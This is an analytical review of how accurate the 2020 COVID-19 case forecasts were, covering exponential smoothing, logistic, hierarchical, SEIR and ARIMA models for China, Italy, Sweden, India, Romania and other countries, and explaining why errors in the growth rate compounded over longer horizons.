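Their method, exponential smoothing, keeps two running estimates: L, the current total, and G, the factor by which the total grows each day. The forecast for tomorrow is L × G. When tomorrow's count arrives, the forecaster calculates the error e as a fraction of the forecast and updates both estimates:

new L = L × G × (1 + αe)  
new G = G × (1 + βe)

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, set how much an error changes the estimates. The forecast for h days ahead is L × Gʰ.

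Suppose L is 1,000 and G is 1.10, so the forecast for tomorrow is 1,100, but the authorities report 1,210, 10% more. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, L becomes 1,188 and G becomes 1.155. The ten-day forecast is then 1,188 × 1.155¹⁰, or about 5,000. It would have been about 3,100 if G had stayed at 1.10, so one day's error raised the ten-day forecast by more than half.

Petropoulos and Makridakis thought it safer to forecast too many cases than too few, so they chose a trend that multiplies cases each day, even in rounds where one that adds a fixed number a day scored better on the usual statistical criteria. Unlike a logistic curve, their model has no upper limit on cases and assumes that growth will continue at its latest rate.

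The table gives their first five rounds. The last column compares the forecast and actual number of new cases during the ten days.

| Forecast for | Forecast total | Upper end of 90% interval | Confirmed | Error in total | Error in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | 209,000 | 534,000 | 43,000 | 388% too high | about 500% too high |
| 20 February | 81,000 | 1.2 million | 75,000 | 8% too high | 18% too high |
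| 1 March | 83,000 | 600,000 | 88,000 | 6% too low | about 40% too low |
| 11 March | 112,000 | 613,000 | 127,000 | 12% too low | 40% too low |
| 21 March | 210,000 | 1.19 million | about 305,000 | 31% too low | 53% too low |

The forecast for 10 February extended the growth of late January, when China's cases were multiplying and the authorities were getting better at finding them. Petropoulos and Makridakis argued that the forecast would have been a good estimate if nothing had changed. Their claim can't be tested, because Wuhan's lockdown was already reducing transmission. The outcome was still inside the 90% interval, whose lower end was 38,000.

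The forecast for 20 February looks accurate partly because Hubei changed its case definition after it was made. The reported total includes roughly 17,400 clinically diagnosed patients. Without them, the total would have been about 58,000 and the forecast would have been 40% too high.

From March the forecasts were too low, because the virus was spreading in South Korea, Iran, Italy and then the United States. The forecast for 21 March implied growth of about 5% a day, but the total grew by about 9% a day. The team suspected that combining China's slowing epidemic with faster ones elsewhere might be a problem, so for that round they also forecast mainland China and the rest of the world separately. The two forecasts added up to 207,000, slightly further from the actual total than the combined forecast, with a narrower prediction interval.

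The model was still more accurate in March than a simple baseline that assumed each ten days would bring as many new cases as the previous ten. That baseline would have been 22% too high for 1 March, 20% too low for 11 March and 46% too low for 21 March.

### The same method until the end of May

Petropoulos, Makridakis and Stylianou (2020), in *COVID-19*, extended the exercise to twelve rounds, ending on 30 May. The forecasts were too low in three rounds, when the virus began spreading rapidly outside China, and too high in the other nine. Errors were large again in the two rounds that ended on 10 and 20 April, which the team attributed to lockdowns and other measures around the world. In the last four rounds, the error in the total was below 3%.

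Those last errors were larger than they look. The world had about 5 million confirmed cases on 20 May, so a 3% error is 150,000 cases, or about a sixth of the new cases in the preceding ten days. The forecasts had still improved, because worldwide growth had become steady, which is when the method works best.

The intervals were too wide. The outcome fell inside the 50% interval in eleven of the twelve rounds, when about six would be expected. If the intervals had been right and the rounds independent, the probability of eleven or more would have been about 0.3%. In the final round, when the total was 5 million and had grown by less than a million in the previous ten days, the team put a 5% chance on more than 15 million cases by 30 May. The total reached about 6 million.

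Petropoulos and colleagues defended the wide intervals by arguing that underestimating a pandemic does more harm than overestimating it, and that cases had grown at least 2.4-fold in three of the earlier rounds. The argument has some force for the forecasts made in March, when cases were growing that fast. It was weak by late May, and a hospital planner could have done little with a range that reached three times the current total.

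When cases came in below the forecast, the team inferred that control measures were working, and when cases came in above it, that governments needed to do more. Such inferences can mislead. In mid-February, the slowing trend had suggested to them that the virus would cause no serious problems outside China. In their late-April summary, *IJF special section* (2020), they took the latest over-forecasts as a hopeful sign that the world was reaching a plateau, but total cases rose from about 3.2 million at the end of April to more than 6 million a month later.

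### Two forecasts of Italy's plateau

Italian doctors diagnosed the first cases of the country's outbreak in southern Lombardy on 21 February. The government closed off 11 municipalities two days later and extended restrictions to the whole country on 9 March. By the end of March, daily new cases had stopped rising, and forecasters tried to estimate where the total would level off.

Megna (2020), in *First month of the epidemic caused by COVID-19 in Italy*, used data from 24 February to 30 March and fitted a log-logistic curve to cumulative cases:

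C(t) = N/(1 + a·tᵇ)

Here t is the number of days since the start, N is the final total, and b is negative, so the term a·tᵇ shrinks towards zero over time. The best fit had b = −3.51. Late in the epidemic, the number of cases still to come is roughly proportional to tᵇ, so it falls by a factor of about 11 between day 50 and day 100. The log-logistic curve therefore has a longer tail than an ordinary logistic curve, in which the cases still to come shrink by a constant percentage a day and eventually disappear much faster.

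Megna forecast a final total of 234,000 cases (95% confidence interval 214,000 to 251,000). Because the curve never becomes completely flat, he defined the end of the epidemic as the first day with fewer than 100 new cases, which was 28 June on his curve. A threshold of 50 would have made that date 21 days later, and a threshold of 200 would have made it 19 days earlier.

*An ARIMA model to forecast the spread and the final size* (Perone, 2020) used five more days of data, up to 4 April, when Italy had about 124,600 cases. Perone fitted an ARIMA(4,2,2) model to daily new cases and forecast that they would fall to nearly zero by about 12 May, with a final total of 194,000 to 206,000 cases. He called that date the "inflection point", but the term normally means the day when new cases peak, and that day had already passed.

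The plateau in Perone's forecast depended on differencing the daily counts twice. A model that does this without a constant extends the latest trend as a straight line. A straight line that falls from about 4,000 new cases a day to zero in 38 days adds about 76,000 cases, which brings the total almost exactly to Perone's. His own statistical tests showed that differencing once was enough to make the series stationary. With one round of differencing and no constant, the model would eventually have predicted the same number of new cases every day, so total cases would not have levelled off.

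The table sets both national forecasts against the official count from Italy's Civil Protection Department.

| | Forecast final total | 31 May: about 233,000 | 30 June: about 240,600 | 31 December: about 2.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perone | about 200,000 | 14% too low | 17% too low | 91% too low |
| Megna | 234,000 | 0.4% too high | 3% too low | 89% too low |

Megna's forecast of the first wave was good even when judged only on new cases. It implied about 132,000 after 30 March, and Italy had about 139,000 by the end of June. Its end date was less accurate, since Italy still had about 170 new cases on 28 June. Perone's total was moderately too low, but his forecast of new cases was further off. It implied 75,000 after 4 April, and there were 116,000. Italy passed the top of his range on 1 May and had about 1,400 new cases on 12 May. Under a steady lockdown, new cases fall by a roughly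 constant percentage each day, so the decline slows over time instead of following a straight line.

The regional forecasts were worse than the national ones.

| Region | Perone | Megna (95% interval) | Count on 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy | 77,000 to 80,000 | 90,500 (82,500 to 97,500) | about 94,000 |
| Emilia-Romagna | 32,600 to 33,400 | 44,000 (38,500 to 51,000) | about 28,500 |
| Veneto | 15,300 to 16,000 | | about 19,300 |
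| Tuscany | 14,400 to 15,200 | | about 10,200 |
| Marche | 6,300 to 7,100 | | about 6,800 |

Perone's forecasts were too low for Lombardy and Veneto and too high for Emilia-Romagna and Tuscany, so his regional errors partly cancel out. Megna's interval contained the count for Lombardy, but his forecast for Emilia-Romagna was 54% too high, and the count there fell far outside his interval. Such forecasts could change greatly with the choice of model. For Marche, Perone's best model predicted that new cases would reach zero in 12 days. He thought this too optimistic, so he averaged it with his second-best model, which must have given about 68 days, to get 40 days.

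Both forecasts assumed that the lockdown would continue, and it did until 4 May, when the government began to lift it in stages. By then most of the first wave's cases had been recorded. Megna's article came out on 1 October, six months after he had finished his analysis and shortly before Italy's autumn wave, which reached about 40,000 new cases a day in mid-November.

A transmission model did worse on timing. *Future of COVID-19 in Italy* (2020) fitted the model to March data and predicted that the epidemic would peak between 28 April and 3 May and be over by the end of July if conditions stayed the same. Daily new cases had peaked on 21 March, and active cases peaked on about 19 April. In July, Italy was still confirming more than 100 cases a day.

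### Why these curves work during a lockdown and not after it

The logistic curve comes from ecology, where K, its upper limit, is the largest population that a habitat can support. The epidemic in Italy slowed because people met less often, not because it had reached a comparable limit. By the end of June the country had confirmed infections in 0.4% of its 60 million people. Even if the authorities had missed nine infections in ten, 96% of the population would still have been susceptible.

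The curve still fits, because a lockdown produces a similar shape. Suppose that 10,000 people catch the virus in one round of transmission and each infects 0.8 others on average. The next rounds bring 8,000 infections, then 6,400, then 5,120, and all the rounds after the first add 40,000 in total. The cumulative total bends towards a plateau, and a curve fitted after the bend can estimate the plateau's height accurately, even if the forecaster doesn't know the reproduction number or why it fell.

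If the government lifts the lockdown and the reproduction number rises to 1.2, the same 10,000 infections lead to 12,000, then 14,400, then 17,280. The total doesn't level off until something else changes. Data collected during the lockdown don't show when the government will lift it or how people will then behave.

Megna listed possible changes in behaviour among the limits of his study. But he also reasoned that, because most Italians had not caught the virus, the epidemic would have to end with the virus dying out. Having so many people still uninfected also made a second wave possible. His fitting procedure could not have predicted one, because it tried only final totals between 30,000 and 300,000.

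### A logistic model for 251 regions

One successful forecast for Italy could be luck, so a better test is to fit the same curve to many places at once and check all the forecasts. Levente Kriston, of the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, did this in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*. He fitted the curve to Johns Hopkins data up to 29 March for 251 countries and administrative regions, published the model in early April, and later compared its forecasts with the counts for 12 April, 29 April and 29 May.

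Half of the regions had 139 cases or fewer, and one had counts for only two days, so Kriston used a hierarchical model. It gives each region its own curve but assumes that the curves' parameters vary around a common average. The less data a region has, the more its curve depends on that average rather than on its own counts. In effect, the model assumes that epidemics everywhere will run a similar course, with control measures of similar timing, strength and effectiveness.

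| Measure | 12 April (2 weeks) | 29 April (1 month) | 29 May (2 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error | 109% | 213% | 425% |
| Typical error, as a factor | 2.5 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Regions forecast at more than 3 times the count | 7.2% | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| Regions forecast at less than a third of the count | 12.4% | 19.5% | 28.7% |
| R² | 0.980 | 0.958 | 0.931 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.935 | 0.828 | 0.679 |

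The typical factor comes from the root mean squared error, which Kriston calculated on the logarithms of the counts. R² measures how closely the forecasts and outcomes move together, and the intraclass correlation measures how closely they agree in absolute size. Both equal 1 for perfect forecasts.

The table shows that forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than three in about one region in five after two weeks and in almost half after two months. This is less favourable than Kriston's conclusion that accuracy was very high in nearly all regions after two weeks, high in most after one month and still notable in the majority after two. The median percentage error stayed below 20% throughout, but forecasts that were too high offset those that were too low in the median.

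The high R² values are also weak evidence of accuracy. Case counts at the end of March ranged from 1 to 140,886 across the regions, so any forecast that put the large outbreaks above the small ones would have scored well. A comparison with a naive baseline would have been more informative, but the study doesn't include one. Even on the last day of the model's own data, its median estimate was about a third below the count that had already been published, while copying that count would have given no error.

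The largest errors were in places where the epidemic did not slow. Among regions with at least 10,000 cases, the two-month forecast was too low by a factor of about 440 for Bangladesh, 110 for Belarus, 100 for Qatar and 48 for India. Overestimates were much smaller, and the largest were for Austria, where the forecast was too high by a factor of 4, and Switzerland, by a factor of 2.8. Kriston attributes both kinds of error to the assumption that control measures would be similar everywhere. Austria and Switzerland suppressed their first waves unusually well, while measures in India, Bangladesh and Qatar may have been less effective.

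The forecasts were better where there were more days of data and where cases had already grown more, as one would expect if the data need to include the bend in the curve. The model does not include lockdowns, but Kriston also warns against taking its good forecasts as evidence that lockdowns were unnecessary. The forecasts were more likely good because most governments introduced similar measures within a few weeks of each other.

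### Sweden, without a general lockdown

Sweden's public health authority recommended voluntary distancing and self-quarantine instead of imposing a legal lockdown, so forecasters had to estimate how much people would change their behaviour on advice alone. Gerlee and colleagues reviewed these forecasts. They found 52 studies published in 2020 that met their initial criteria, and kept the 12 that passed a check for bias covering data quality, assumptions and validation. They also included four reports by the public health authority that had failed the check, because these had mattered for policy.

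Sweden had no reliable count of cases to compare the forecasts with, because it at first tested only patients with severe symptoms and later tested many mild cases. The authority estimated that 98.7% of infections were unconfirmed, so the reviewers had to multiply its predictions of reported cases by about 77 to compare them with other teams' predictions of all infections. The five case predictions were also easy, since they were made between April and July and all put the peak in the first half of April.

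Forecasters at the University of Oxford dated Sweden's peak in confirmed cases to 24 April, but had to withdraw that date in early June after a sudden jump in the count, according to *COVID-19 short-term forecasts Confirmed 2020-06-29 Latin American Countries* (2020).

The reviewers could also score forecasts of the number of intensive-care patients in the Stockholm region and of cumulative deaths in Sweden. They read the predicted values off the published graphs and calculated the mean absolute percentage error over the period each model covered. The forecasts came from the public health authority, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), and research teams whose lead authors were Sjödin, Bryant, Gardner, Kamerlin and Soubeyrand. Gardner's preprint and Kamerlin's article are two versions of the same work.

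| Forecast | Quantity | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Sjödin, journal version | Intensive care | 14% |
| Sjödin, preprint | Intensive care | 22% |
| Public health authority, March | Intensive care | 224% |
| Public health authority, May | Intensive care | 277% |
| Public health authority, April | Intensive care | 346% |
| Gardner, preprint | Intensive care | 868% |
| Kamerlin, journal version | Intensive care | 931% |
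| Bryant | Deaths | 18% |
| ECDC, first report | Deaths | 23% |
| ECDC, September update | Deaths | 43% |
| Sjödin, journal version | Deaths | 49% |
| Soubeyrand | Deaths | 390% |

The review's abstract reports four studies with errors below 20%, but its tables show only two forecasts below 20% and four below 30%. Two of those four are versions of the same model by Sjödin's team. The preprint used data through the peak in intensive-care patients, while the journal version used data through the end of May, so the journal version's lower error is partly due to the team already knowing more of the outcome. The four intensive-care forecasts completed before the peak all had average errors above 200%, which means they were much too high for at least part of the period.

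More data did not reliably make forecasts more accurate. Bryant's team had the least data relative to the length of their forecast and the smallest error for deaths, while the ECDC's September update had the most data and an error of 43%. Gerlee and colleagues suggest that an SEIR-type model that fits the start of an epidemic badly will usually not improve with a longer data series.

It is hard to tell what the forecasts assumed about behaviour and policy. Gerlee and colleagues concluded that most of the modelling was scenario analysis, although the papers often didn't make that clear. Sjödin's team aimed to create scenarios with different amounts of social distancing and different infectious periods, but used "predict" or "prediction" 16 times in the article. The reviewers had to contact the team to learn which scenario had been fitted to the data. The ECDC used "scenario", "prediction"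 and "projection" interchangeably, and the public health authority documented its models too poorly for the reviewers to say why the models failed.

Some of the large errors may therefore come from projections that assumed conditions that never occurred. A hospital manager who read one of those projections as a prediction would still have prepared for several times more patients than arrived.

Kriston's logistic model, by contrast, forecast too few cases. Its two-week forecast for Sweden was less than a third of the confirmed count. Sweden's lack of a lockdown may be part of the reason, since the model's curve for Sweden was influenced by countries that had one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the forecast for Belgium, which did have a lockdown, was even further below the count.

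Some evidence suggests that strict controls make an epidemic easier to forecast. Petropoulos and colleagues applied exponential smoothing to deaths in Sweden, Denmark and Norway and found that stricter policies were associated with narrower prediction intervals. Sweden and Denmark had similar death rates at the end of March, but Denmark's rose more slowly afterwards. But three countries are too few to separate the effect of policy from other differences. Norway had fewer deaths than Denmark despite looser rules, which the team attributed to factors such as Norway's much lower population density and smaller share of older people.

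## April to August 2020: ARIMA forecasts where cases kept rising

Kriston's logistic curves were furthest off in countries such as India, where the epidemic did not slow. An ARIMA model has no upper limit on cases, so it might do better there. From April 2020, several teams published ARIMA forecasts for such countries, covering one week to more than two months ahead. Benvenuto and colleagues had forecast only two days ahead in February. Most of the later forecasts were too low where cases were growing faster.

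### India in April

India went into a national lockdown on 25 March. *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Tandon, Ranjan and colleagues, 2020) fitted an ARIMA(2,2,2) model to cumulative cases up to 13 April and forecast the next 20 days. *Short-term forecasts of COVID-19 spread across Indian states until 1 May 2020* (Poonia and Azad, 2020) used eight more days of data and forecast ten days ahead. Poonia and Azad modelled the square roots of daily new cases to even out the swings in the series. The table compares both forecasts with Johns Hopkins counts.

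| | Tandon and colleagues | Poonia and Azad |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 13 April | 21 April |
| Model | (2,2,2), cumulative cases | (1,1,2), square roots of new cases |
| Target date | 3 May | 1 May |
| Forecast | 30,990 | 36,336 |
| 95% interval | 24,252 to 37,728 | 30,885 to 42,919 |
| Reported | about 42,500 | about 37,300 |
| Error in total | 27% too low | 3% too low |
| Error in new cases | 36% too low | 5% too low |

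Tandon and colleagues had a harder task than Poonia and Azad because they forecast twice as far ahead. But after ten days their forecast was already 11% too low, against 3% for Poonia and Azad. Tandon and colleagues described the growth in cases as exponential, yet from 20 April their forecast adds about 1,044 cases every day. India's daily count rose from about 1,000 in mid-April to 2,800 on 3 May. Repeating the 1,248 new cases of 13 April for 20 days would have given a better forecast, 17% too low. Poonia and Azad forecast that daily new cases would rise from 1,473 on 23 April to 1,816 on 1 May.

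Tandon and colleagues could not include the lockdown in their model, but they expected new cases to start falling after about 20 days if the authorities enforced it strictly. They attributed part of the expected rise to a large gathering held just before the lockdown and to untested people who were infected but had no symptoms. The government kept the lockdown in place throughout the forecast window, while India's total tests rose from about 220,000 by 13 April to just over a million by 3 May. The share of tests that found a case fell slightly, so wider testing probably accounts for part of the rise in the case count.

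Poonia and Azad also forecast cases in individual states, and suggested that these forecasts showed where the government could loosen the lockdown. They forecast 9,787 cases in Maharashtra, the worst-affected state, which reported about 11,500. For Kerala, where growth was slowing, they forecast 449, and the state reported about 500. These two forecasts were less accurate than the national one, although they correctly put Maharashtra far above Kerala.

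### Why the errors have a direction

A model that differences cumulative cases twice and has no constant soon settles into a straight line:

C(T + h) ≈ C(T) + b·h

Here T is the last day of data, h is the number of days ahead, and b is the model's estimate of current daily new cases. If daily new cases rise by g each day instead of staying at b, the forecast of total cases falls short by g + 2g + … + hg, which is g·h(h + 1)/2. With g = 50, the shortfall is 1,800 cases after eight days and 10,500 after twenty. Tandon and colleagues' forecast for India was about 1,600 cases short after eight days and 11,500 after twenty, so daily new cases rising by about 50 each day would explain most of the error.

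If a lockdown makes new cases fall, g is negative and the same model forecasts too many cases, as happened for Italy. Singh, Rani and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of the COVID-19 Pandemic for the Top 15 Affected Countries*, used counts up to 24 April to predict that confirmed cases would double by 7 July in every country they studied except China, Switzerland and Germany. Italy had about 193,000 cases on 24 April, so doubling meant about 386,000. It had about 242,000 on 7 July, so the forecast was 60% too high for total cases and about four times the actual number for new cases.

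Singh and colleagues do not report the orders of their models, but their prediction is consistent with linear growth. Italy confirmed about 3,000 new cases on 24 April. If it had confirmed that many every day for 74 days, its total would have reached about 415,000, slightly more than double the total on 24 April. But daily new cases were falling under the lockdown, and they kept falling after the government began to lift it in May.

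The forecasts for individual countries appear only as graphs, so the predicted doubling of cases is the only prediction that is easy to check for all of them. The table shows how many times cases actually multiplied in the twelve countries where a doubling was forecast.

| Growth in total cases, 24 April to 7 July | Countries |
|---|---|
| about 30 times | Brazil |
| about 10 times | Russia |
| about 3 times | United States, Iran |
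| 2.4 times | Canada |
| about 2 times | United Kingdom, Turkey |
| 1.4 times | Belgium, the Netherlands |
| less than 1.3 times | Italy, Spain, France |

The prediction was about right for two countries, too low for five and too high for five. The team was right about the three exceptions, where the epidemic had nearly ended or was slowing quickly. Cases did not catch up with the high forecasts soon after the target date. On 24 July, 17 days after that date, WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) still listed only 270,166 cases for Spain, which had about 220,000 in April.

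Singh and colleagues acknowledged that an ARIMA model does not allow for changes during the forecast period, and that any slowdown would depend on government action and public awareness. They did not say which measures they expected to continue, although in a 74-day forecast that assumption matters more than the choice of model.

*Estimating COVID-19 cases in Makkah region of Saudi Arabia* (Awwad, Mohamoud and Abonazel, 2021) describes an ARIMA(2,1,1) forecast by Alzahrani and colleagues that Saudi Arabia would have more than 127,000 cases by 21 May unless it took strict precautions. The country had about 65,000 on that date, so the forecast was almost twice the actual number. But Saudi cities were under curfew from 23 March to 28 May, so the forecast is better read as a projection for a scenario that did not occur.

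The direction of the error also depends on which series the forecaster differences. Perone's forecast of Italy's new cases reached zero too soon because he twice differenced daily new cases rather than cumulative cases. *Indian COVID-19 dynamics* used an ARIMA(1,3,2) model of cumulative cases for 26 June to 5 July. Differencing cumulative cases three times lets forecast new cases keep rising along their latest trend, which suits an accelerating epidemic but would overshoot when growth slows.

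### Seven days ahead in Japan and South Korea

Duan and Zhang (2020), in *ARIMA modelling and forecasting of irregularly patterned COVID-19 outbreaks*, used daily new cases in Japan and South Korea up to 26 April to forecast the following seven days. Both countries were past their first peak, and a short forecast leaves less time for the trend to change.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Model | (6,1,7) | (2,1,3) |
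| Forecast new cases, 27 April to 3 May | 1,846 | 38 |
| Reported | roughly 1,600 to 1,700 | 65 |
| Error | about 10% to 15% too high | 41% too low |
| 95% interval for 3 May alone | −23 to 310 | −381 to 392 |

The forecast for Japan was good, given how hard new cases are to forecast. The error for South Korea was large as a percentage, but it was only 27 cases. A naive forecast that repeated the previous week's 67 confirmed cases would have been more accurate there.

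The intervals were of little use because they included negative case counts, which are impossible, and had an upper limit of 392 when the daily count was about ten. South Korea had confirmed around 900 cases in one day at the end of February, and the model assumes that errors are as large in quiet weeks as they were then. Fitting the model to logarithms or square roots of the counts would have reduced this problem.

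### Nine countries in July

*Forecasting the Spreading of COVID-19 across Nine Countries* (Ilie, Cojocariu and colleagues, 2020) forecasts cumulative cases in six countries in central and eastern Europe and in the three countries with the most cases, the United States, Brazil and India. It uses data from 10 March to 10 July and forecasts 14 days ahead, to 24 July. The table compares these forecasts with WHO's counts for that day. The fit error is the average percentage error the paper reports for each model.

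| Country | Model | Fit error | Forecast (95% interval) | Reported | Error in total | Error in new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | (1,1,0) | 4.7% | 59,679 (50,827 to 68,532) | 62,823 | 5% too low | 29% too low |
| Romania | (3,2,2) | 1.4% | 38,651 (36,693 to 40,608) | 41,275 | 6% too low | 27% too low |
| Moldova | (3,2,2) | 2.8% | 21,602 (20,157 to 23,046) | 22,105 | 2% too low | 15% too low |
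| Serbia | (3,1,1) | 2.2% | 21,314 (19,346 to 23,281) | 22,443 | 5% too low | 22% too low |
| Bulgaria | (1,0,3) | 3.0% | 10,001 (9,436 to 10,565) | 9,853 | 1% too high | 5% too high |
| Hungary | (1,2,0) | 2.1% | 4,319 (3,251 to 5,388) | 4,398 | 2% too low | 44% too low |
| United States | (1,1,0) | 3.2% | 3.91 million (3.50 to 4.31) | 3.94 million | 1% too low | 4% too low |
| Brazil | (0,2,1) | 4.1% | 2.24 million (2.12 to 2.37) | 2.23 million | 1% too high | 3% too high |
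| India | (0,2,0) | 2.8% | 1.16 million (1.12 to 1.21) | 1.29 million | 10% too low | 25% too low |

Seven of the nine forecasts were too low. The two outcomes outside the intervals, in Romania and India, were both above the upper limit.

India's model, ARIMA(0,2,0), has no coefficients. It forecasts the last day's 26,506 new cases for each of the next 14 days, as a naive baseline would. By 24 July, the daily count had nearly doubled to 49,310. The government had been lifting the lockdown in stages since June, and the model could not take this into account.

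The model for Ukraine differences cumulative cases only once and multiplies each day's new cases by 0.944 to get the next day's. It therefore forecast that new cases would fall from 773 on 11 July to 365 on 24 July, but Ukraine reported 972 that day.

The United States had the same type of model, but with a multiplier of 0.994, so it forecast almost constant new cases, which turned out to be right. In early July the country was setting records, with 52,982 positive tests in one day, and states were pausing or reversing their reopening, according to International SOS's *Case Summary* (2020). New cases then levelled off at about 64,000 a day. The model did not account for the states' decisions, but they probably helped new cases level off.

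Brazil's forecast matched closely partly because of the date chosen for the comparison. WHO recorded 67,860 new Brazilian cases on 24 July, far more than the 37,700 a day in the forecast. A day earlier, the forecast was 2% too high. The date also matters for Romania, because the team used the national government's counts, which appeared in WHO's report a day later. The Romanian forecast was 9% too low, rather than 6%, when compared with the 42,394 cases WHO listed on 25 July.

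Ilie and colleagues noted that countries differ in their capacity to find cases, but their models don't account for changes in testing. They also present the forecasts for the first and last days as a range, such as "52,816–59,679" for Ukraine. A reader could mistake this for the prediction interval, which was about two and a half times as wide by the last day.

### How the papers judged their own models

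Ilie and colleagues chose the model with the lowest fit error for each country and concluded that ARIMA models are suitable for prediction. But fit error measures how well a model reproduces the data used to estimate it. Each fitted value is also only one day ahead of known counts, while the forecasts ran to 14 days. For India on 10 July, a one-day forecast of no new cases would have put the total only 3.3% too low.

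The fit errors were also a poor guide to forecast accuracy. Romania had the smallest fit error but the second-largest forecast error for the 24 July total, while Brazil had the second-largest fit error and the smallest forecast error. For India, the team chose the model with the largest root mean squared error of the five it listed, because that model had the smallest percentage error. Percentage error gives a miss of five cases in March, when India had 50, the same weight as a miss of nearly 80,000 in July.

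The article appeared on 30 July, six days after the last forecast date, but did not compare its forecasts with the outcomes. Duan and Zhang published theirs more than three weeks after the week they had forecast. They judged their models by whether the remaining errors looked random. This check shows whether a model has used the patterns in past data, not whether those patterns will continue.

Tandon and colleagues compared seven methods, and in their table ARIMA had the lowest error on only one of three measures, percentage error, although they stated that it was lowest on all three. Double exponential smoothing, a relative of the method that Petropoulos and Makridakis used, had a lower average absolute error (52.2 cases against 58.3) and a lower average squared error. India had just three confirmed cases for most of February, so a large part of ARIMA's percentage error score came from weeks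 when there was almost nothing to predict.

Singh and colleagues reported Akaike information criterion (AIC) values of about 20 for cases, 14 for deaths and 16 for recoveries, and called them acceptable. The AIC weighs how closely a model fits the data against how many coefficients it uses. It can only rank models fitted to the same data, so no value is good in itself. For example, counting cases in thousands would change the AIC without changing the forecast.

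Poonia and Azad tested their methods on data they had held back. Using earlier counts, they forecast India's case total for 12 April as 8,064 with ARIMA and 8,936 with exponential smoothing. The actual count was 9,205, inside both 95% intervals. This test is much better evidence of forecast accuracy than a fit error, but it covers only one date, and the ARIMA model they tested had different orders from the one they later used.

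### Romania, month by month

In a later paper, *Testing the Accuracy of the ARIMA Models*, Ilie, Ciobica and Doroftei (2020) fitted a separate model to each month of Romanian data from March to August and forecast the first 14 days of the next month. They used two statistics programs, Statgraphics and SPSS, with the same model orders in both. They concluded that ARIMA was useful and that both programs were effective, but that Statgraphics was the better choice.

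Their evidence was again the fit error. In Statgraphics, it fell from 9.3% in March to 0.16% in August, while the average absolute error rose from 22 cases to 113. The percentage fell because the cumulative total had grown from a few hundred cases to more than 50,000.

The paper appeared on 27 October, six weeks after its last forecast date, but it has no table comparing its forecasts with later counts. The table below compares the two, using the Romanian government's totals.

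| Data from | Model | Forecast for | Statgraphics | SPSS | Reported | Statgraphics error | SPSS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | (1,2,1) | 14 April | 5,673 | 6,715 | about 6,900 | 18% too low | 2% too low |
| April | (3,2,2) | 14 May | 16,896 | 16,756 | about 16,200 | 4% too high | 3% too high |
| May | (3,1,3) | 14 June | 21,281 | 21,911 | about 22,000 | 3% too low | under 1% too low |
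| June | (3,2,2) | 14 July | 32,341 | 33,181 | about 33,600 | 4% too low | 1% too low |
| July | (3,1,3) | 14 August | 75,717 | 67,467 | about 68,000 | 11% too high | 1% too low |
| August | (2,2,2) | 14 September | 103,777 | 103,059 | about 104,200 | under 1% too low | 1% too low |

The Statgraphics models had the lower fit error in all six months, but the SPSS forecasts were more accurate in five of them. In March, the SPSS model had a fit error of 57.5%, yet its forecast was within 2% of the count two weeks later.

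The main difference seems to be that the SPSS models included a constant. In a twice-differenced model, a constant lets daily new cases rise or fall by a fixed number each day instead of staying level. The constant was about 9 in March, so the SPSS forecast had daily new cases rising by about 9 each day, while the Statgraphics forecast settled at about 250 new cases a day. Romania's epidemic was accelerating, so the Statgraphics forecast, a straight line in total cases, was too low, as the straight-line forecast for India was.

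The April model, by contrast, forecast too many cases. Romania was under a state of emergency until 14 May, and new cases were falling. Statgraphics forecast about 330 new cases a day, 16% more than the actual average of 286. The actual total was below the 95% intervals of both programs.

The Statgraphics forecast for August overshot even though its model differenced the data only once. Romania's daily cases had risen steeply in July, and the model continued that growth, from about 1,400 new cases on 2 August to 2,200 on 14 August. The country actually averaged about 1,200 a day, so the forecast of new cases was 45% too high.

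## Why small errors became large ones

The ARIMA forecasts of three weeks or less mostly missed the total by under 30%. Singh and colleagues' forecast for Brazil, made 74 days ahead, was too low by a factor of about 15. Long-range forecasts can fail this badly because a small error in the growth rate becomes a large error in the total, and because the early part of a case curve contains little information about its peak. In the spring and summer of 2020, several teams worked out the mathematics of these errors or measured them by testing simple models on past data.

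### How an error in the growth rate compounds

Suppose a country has 1,000 cases. One forecaster estimates that cases double every 5 days, and another that they double every 6 days.

| Days ahead | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 6 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 64,000 | 32,000 | 2 |
| 60 | 4.1 million | 1.0 million | 4 |

Under exponential growth, C₀ cases become C₀ × e^(rh) after h days, where the growth rate r is ln 2 divided by the doubling time. The rate is 0.139 a day for the first forecaster and 0.116 for the second. If a forecaster's growth rate is wrong by δ, the forecast is wrong by a factor of e^(δh). The two forecasters' rates differ by 0.023, so the ratio between their forecasts doubles every 30 days. An error in the starting count stays the same in percentage terms, so a forecaster who starts with 10% too many cases will still have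 10% too many after two months.

In early 2020, estimates of the growth rate differed by much more than this. *A quantitative compendium of COVID-19 epidemiology* (2020) lists published doubling times for the Chinese epidemic that range from 2.3 to 7.4 days. Over 30 days, 1,000 cases would become 8.4 million at the fastest rate and about 17,000 at the slowest. The estimates differ partly because they use different periods and data. The slowest, for example, covers cases only up to 4 January. But a forecaster in late January still had to choose among them.

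The growth rate was hard to measure partly because chance events, such as one person infecting many others, can distort it when there are few cases, as *Calibrated Intervention and Containment of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) points out. The counts were also out of date. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) found that cases in European countries with large outbreaks doubled about every three days or faster until control measures began. In almost every place it examined, the average time from infection to hospital was at least nine days, long enough for three doublings. Cases could therefore grow about eightfold after a lockdown had cut transmission, and the growth rate measured during those days described the period before the lockdown.

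Errors matter most when the reproduction number is close to 1. If 1,000 infected people each infect 1.1 others on average, the tenth round of transmission produces about 2,600 infections. If they infect 0.9 others, it produces about 350. In *What models can and cannot tell us about COVID-19* (2020), Siegenfeld, Taleb and Bar-Yam warned that a very small change in the strength of control measures could make the difference between exponential growth and exponential decline. They saw little point in making a model 10% more precise when other assumptions left an uncertainty of 50%.

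### Why early data can't fix the peak

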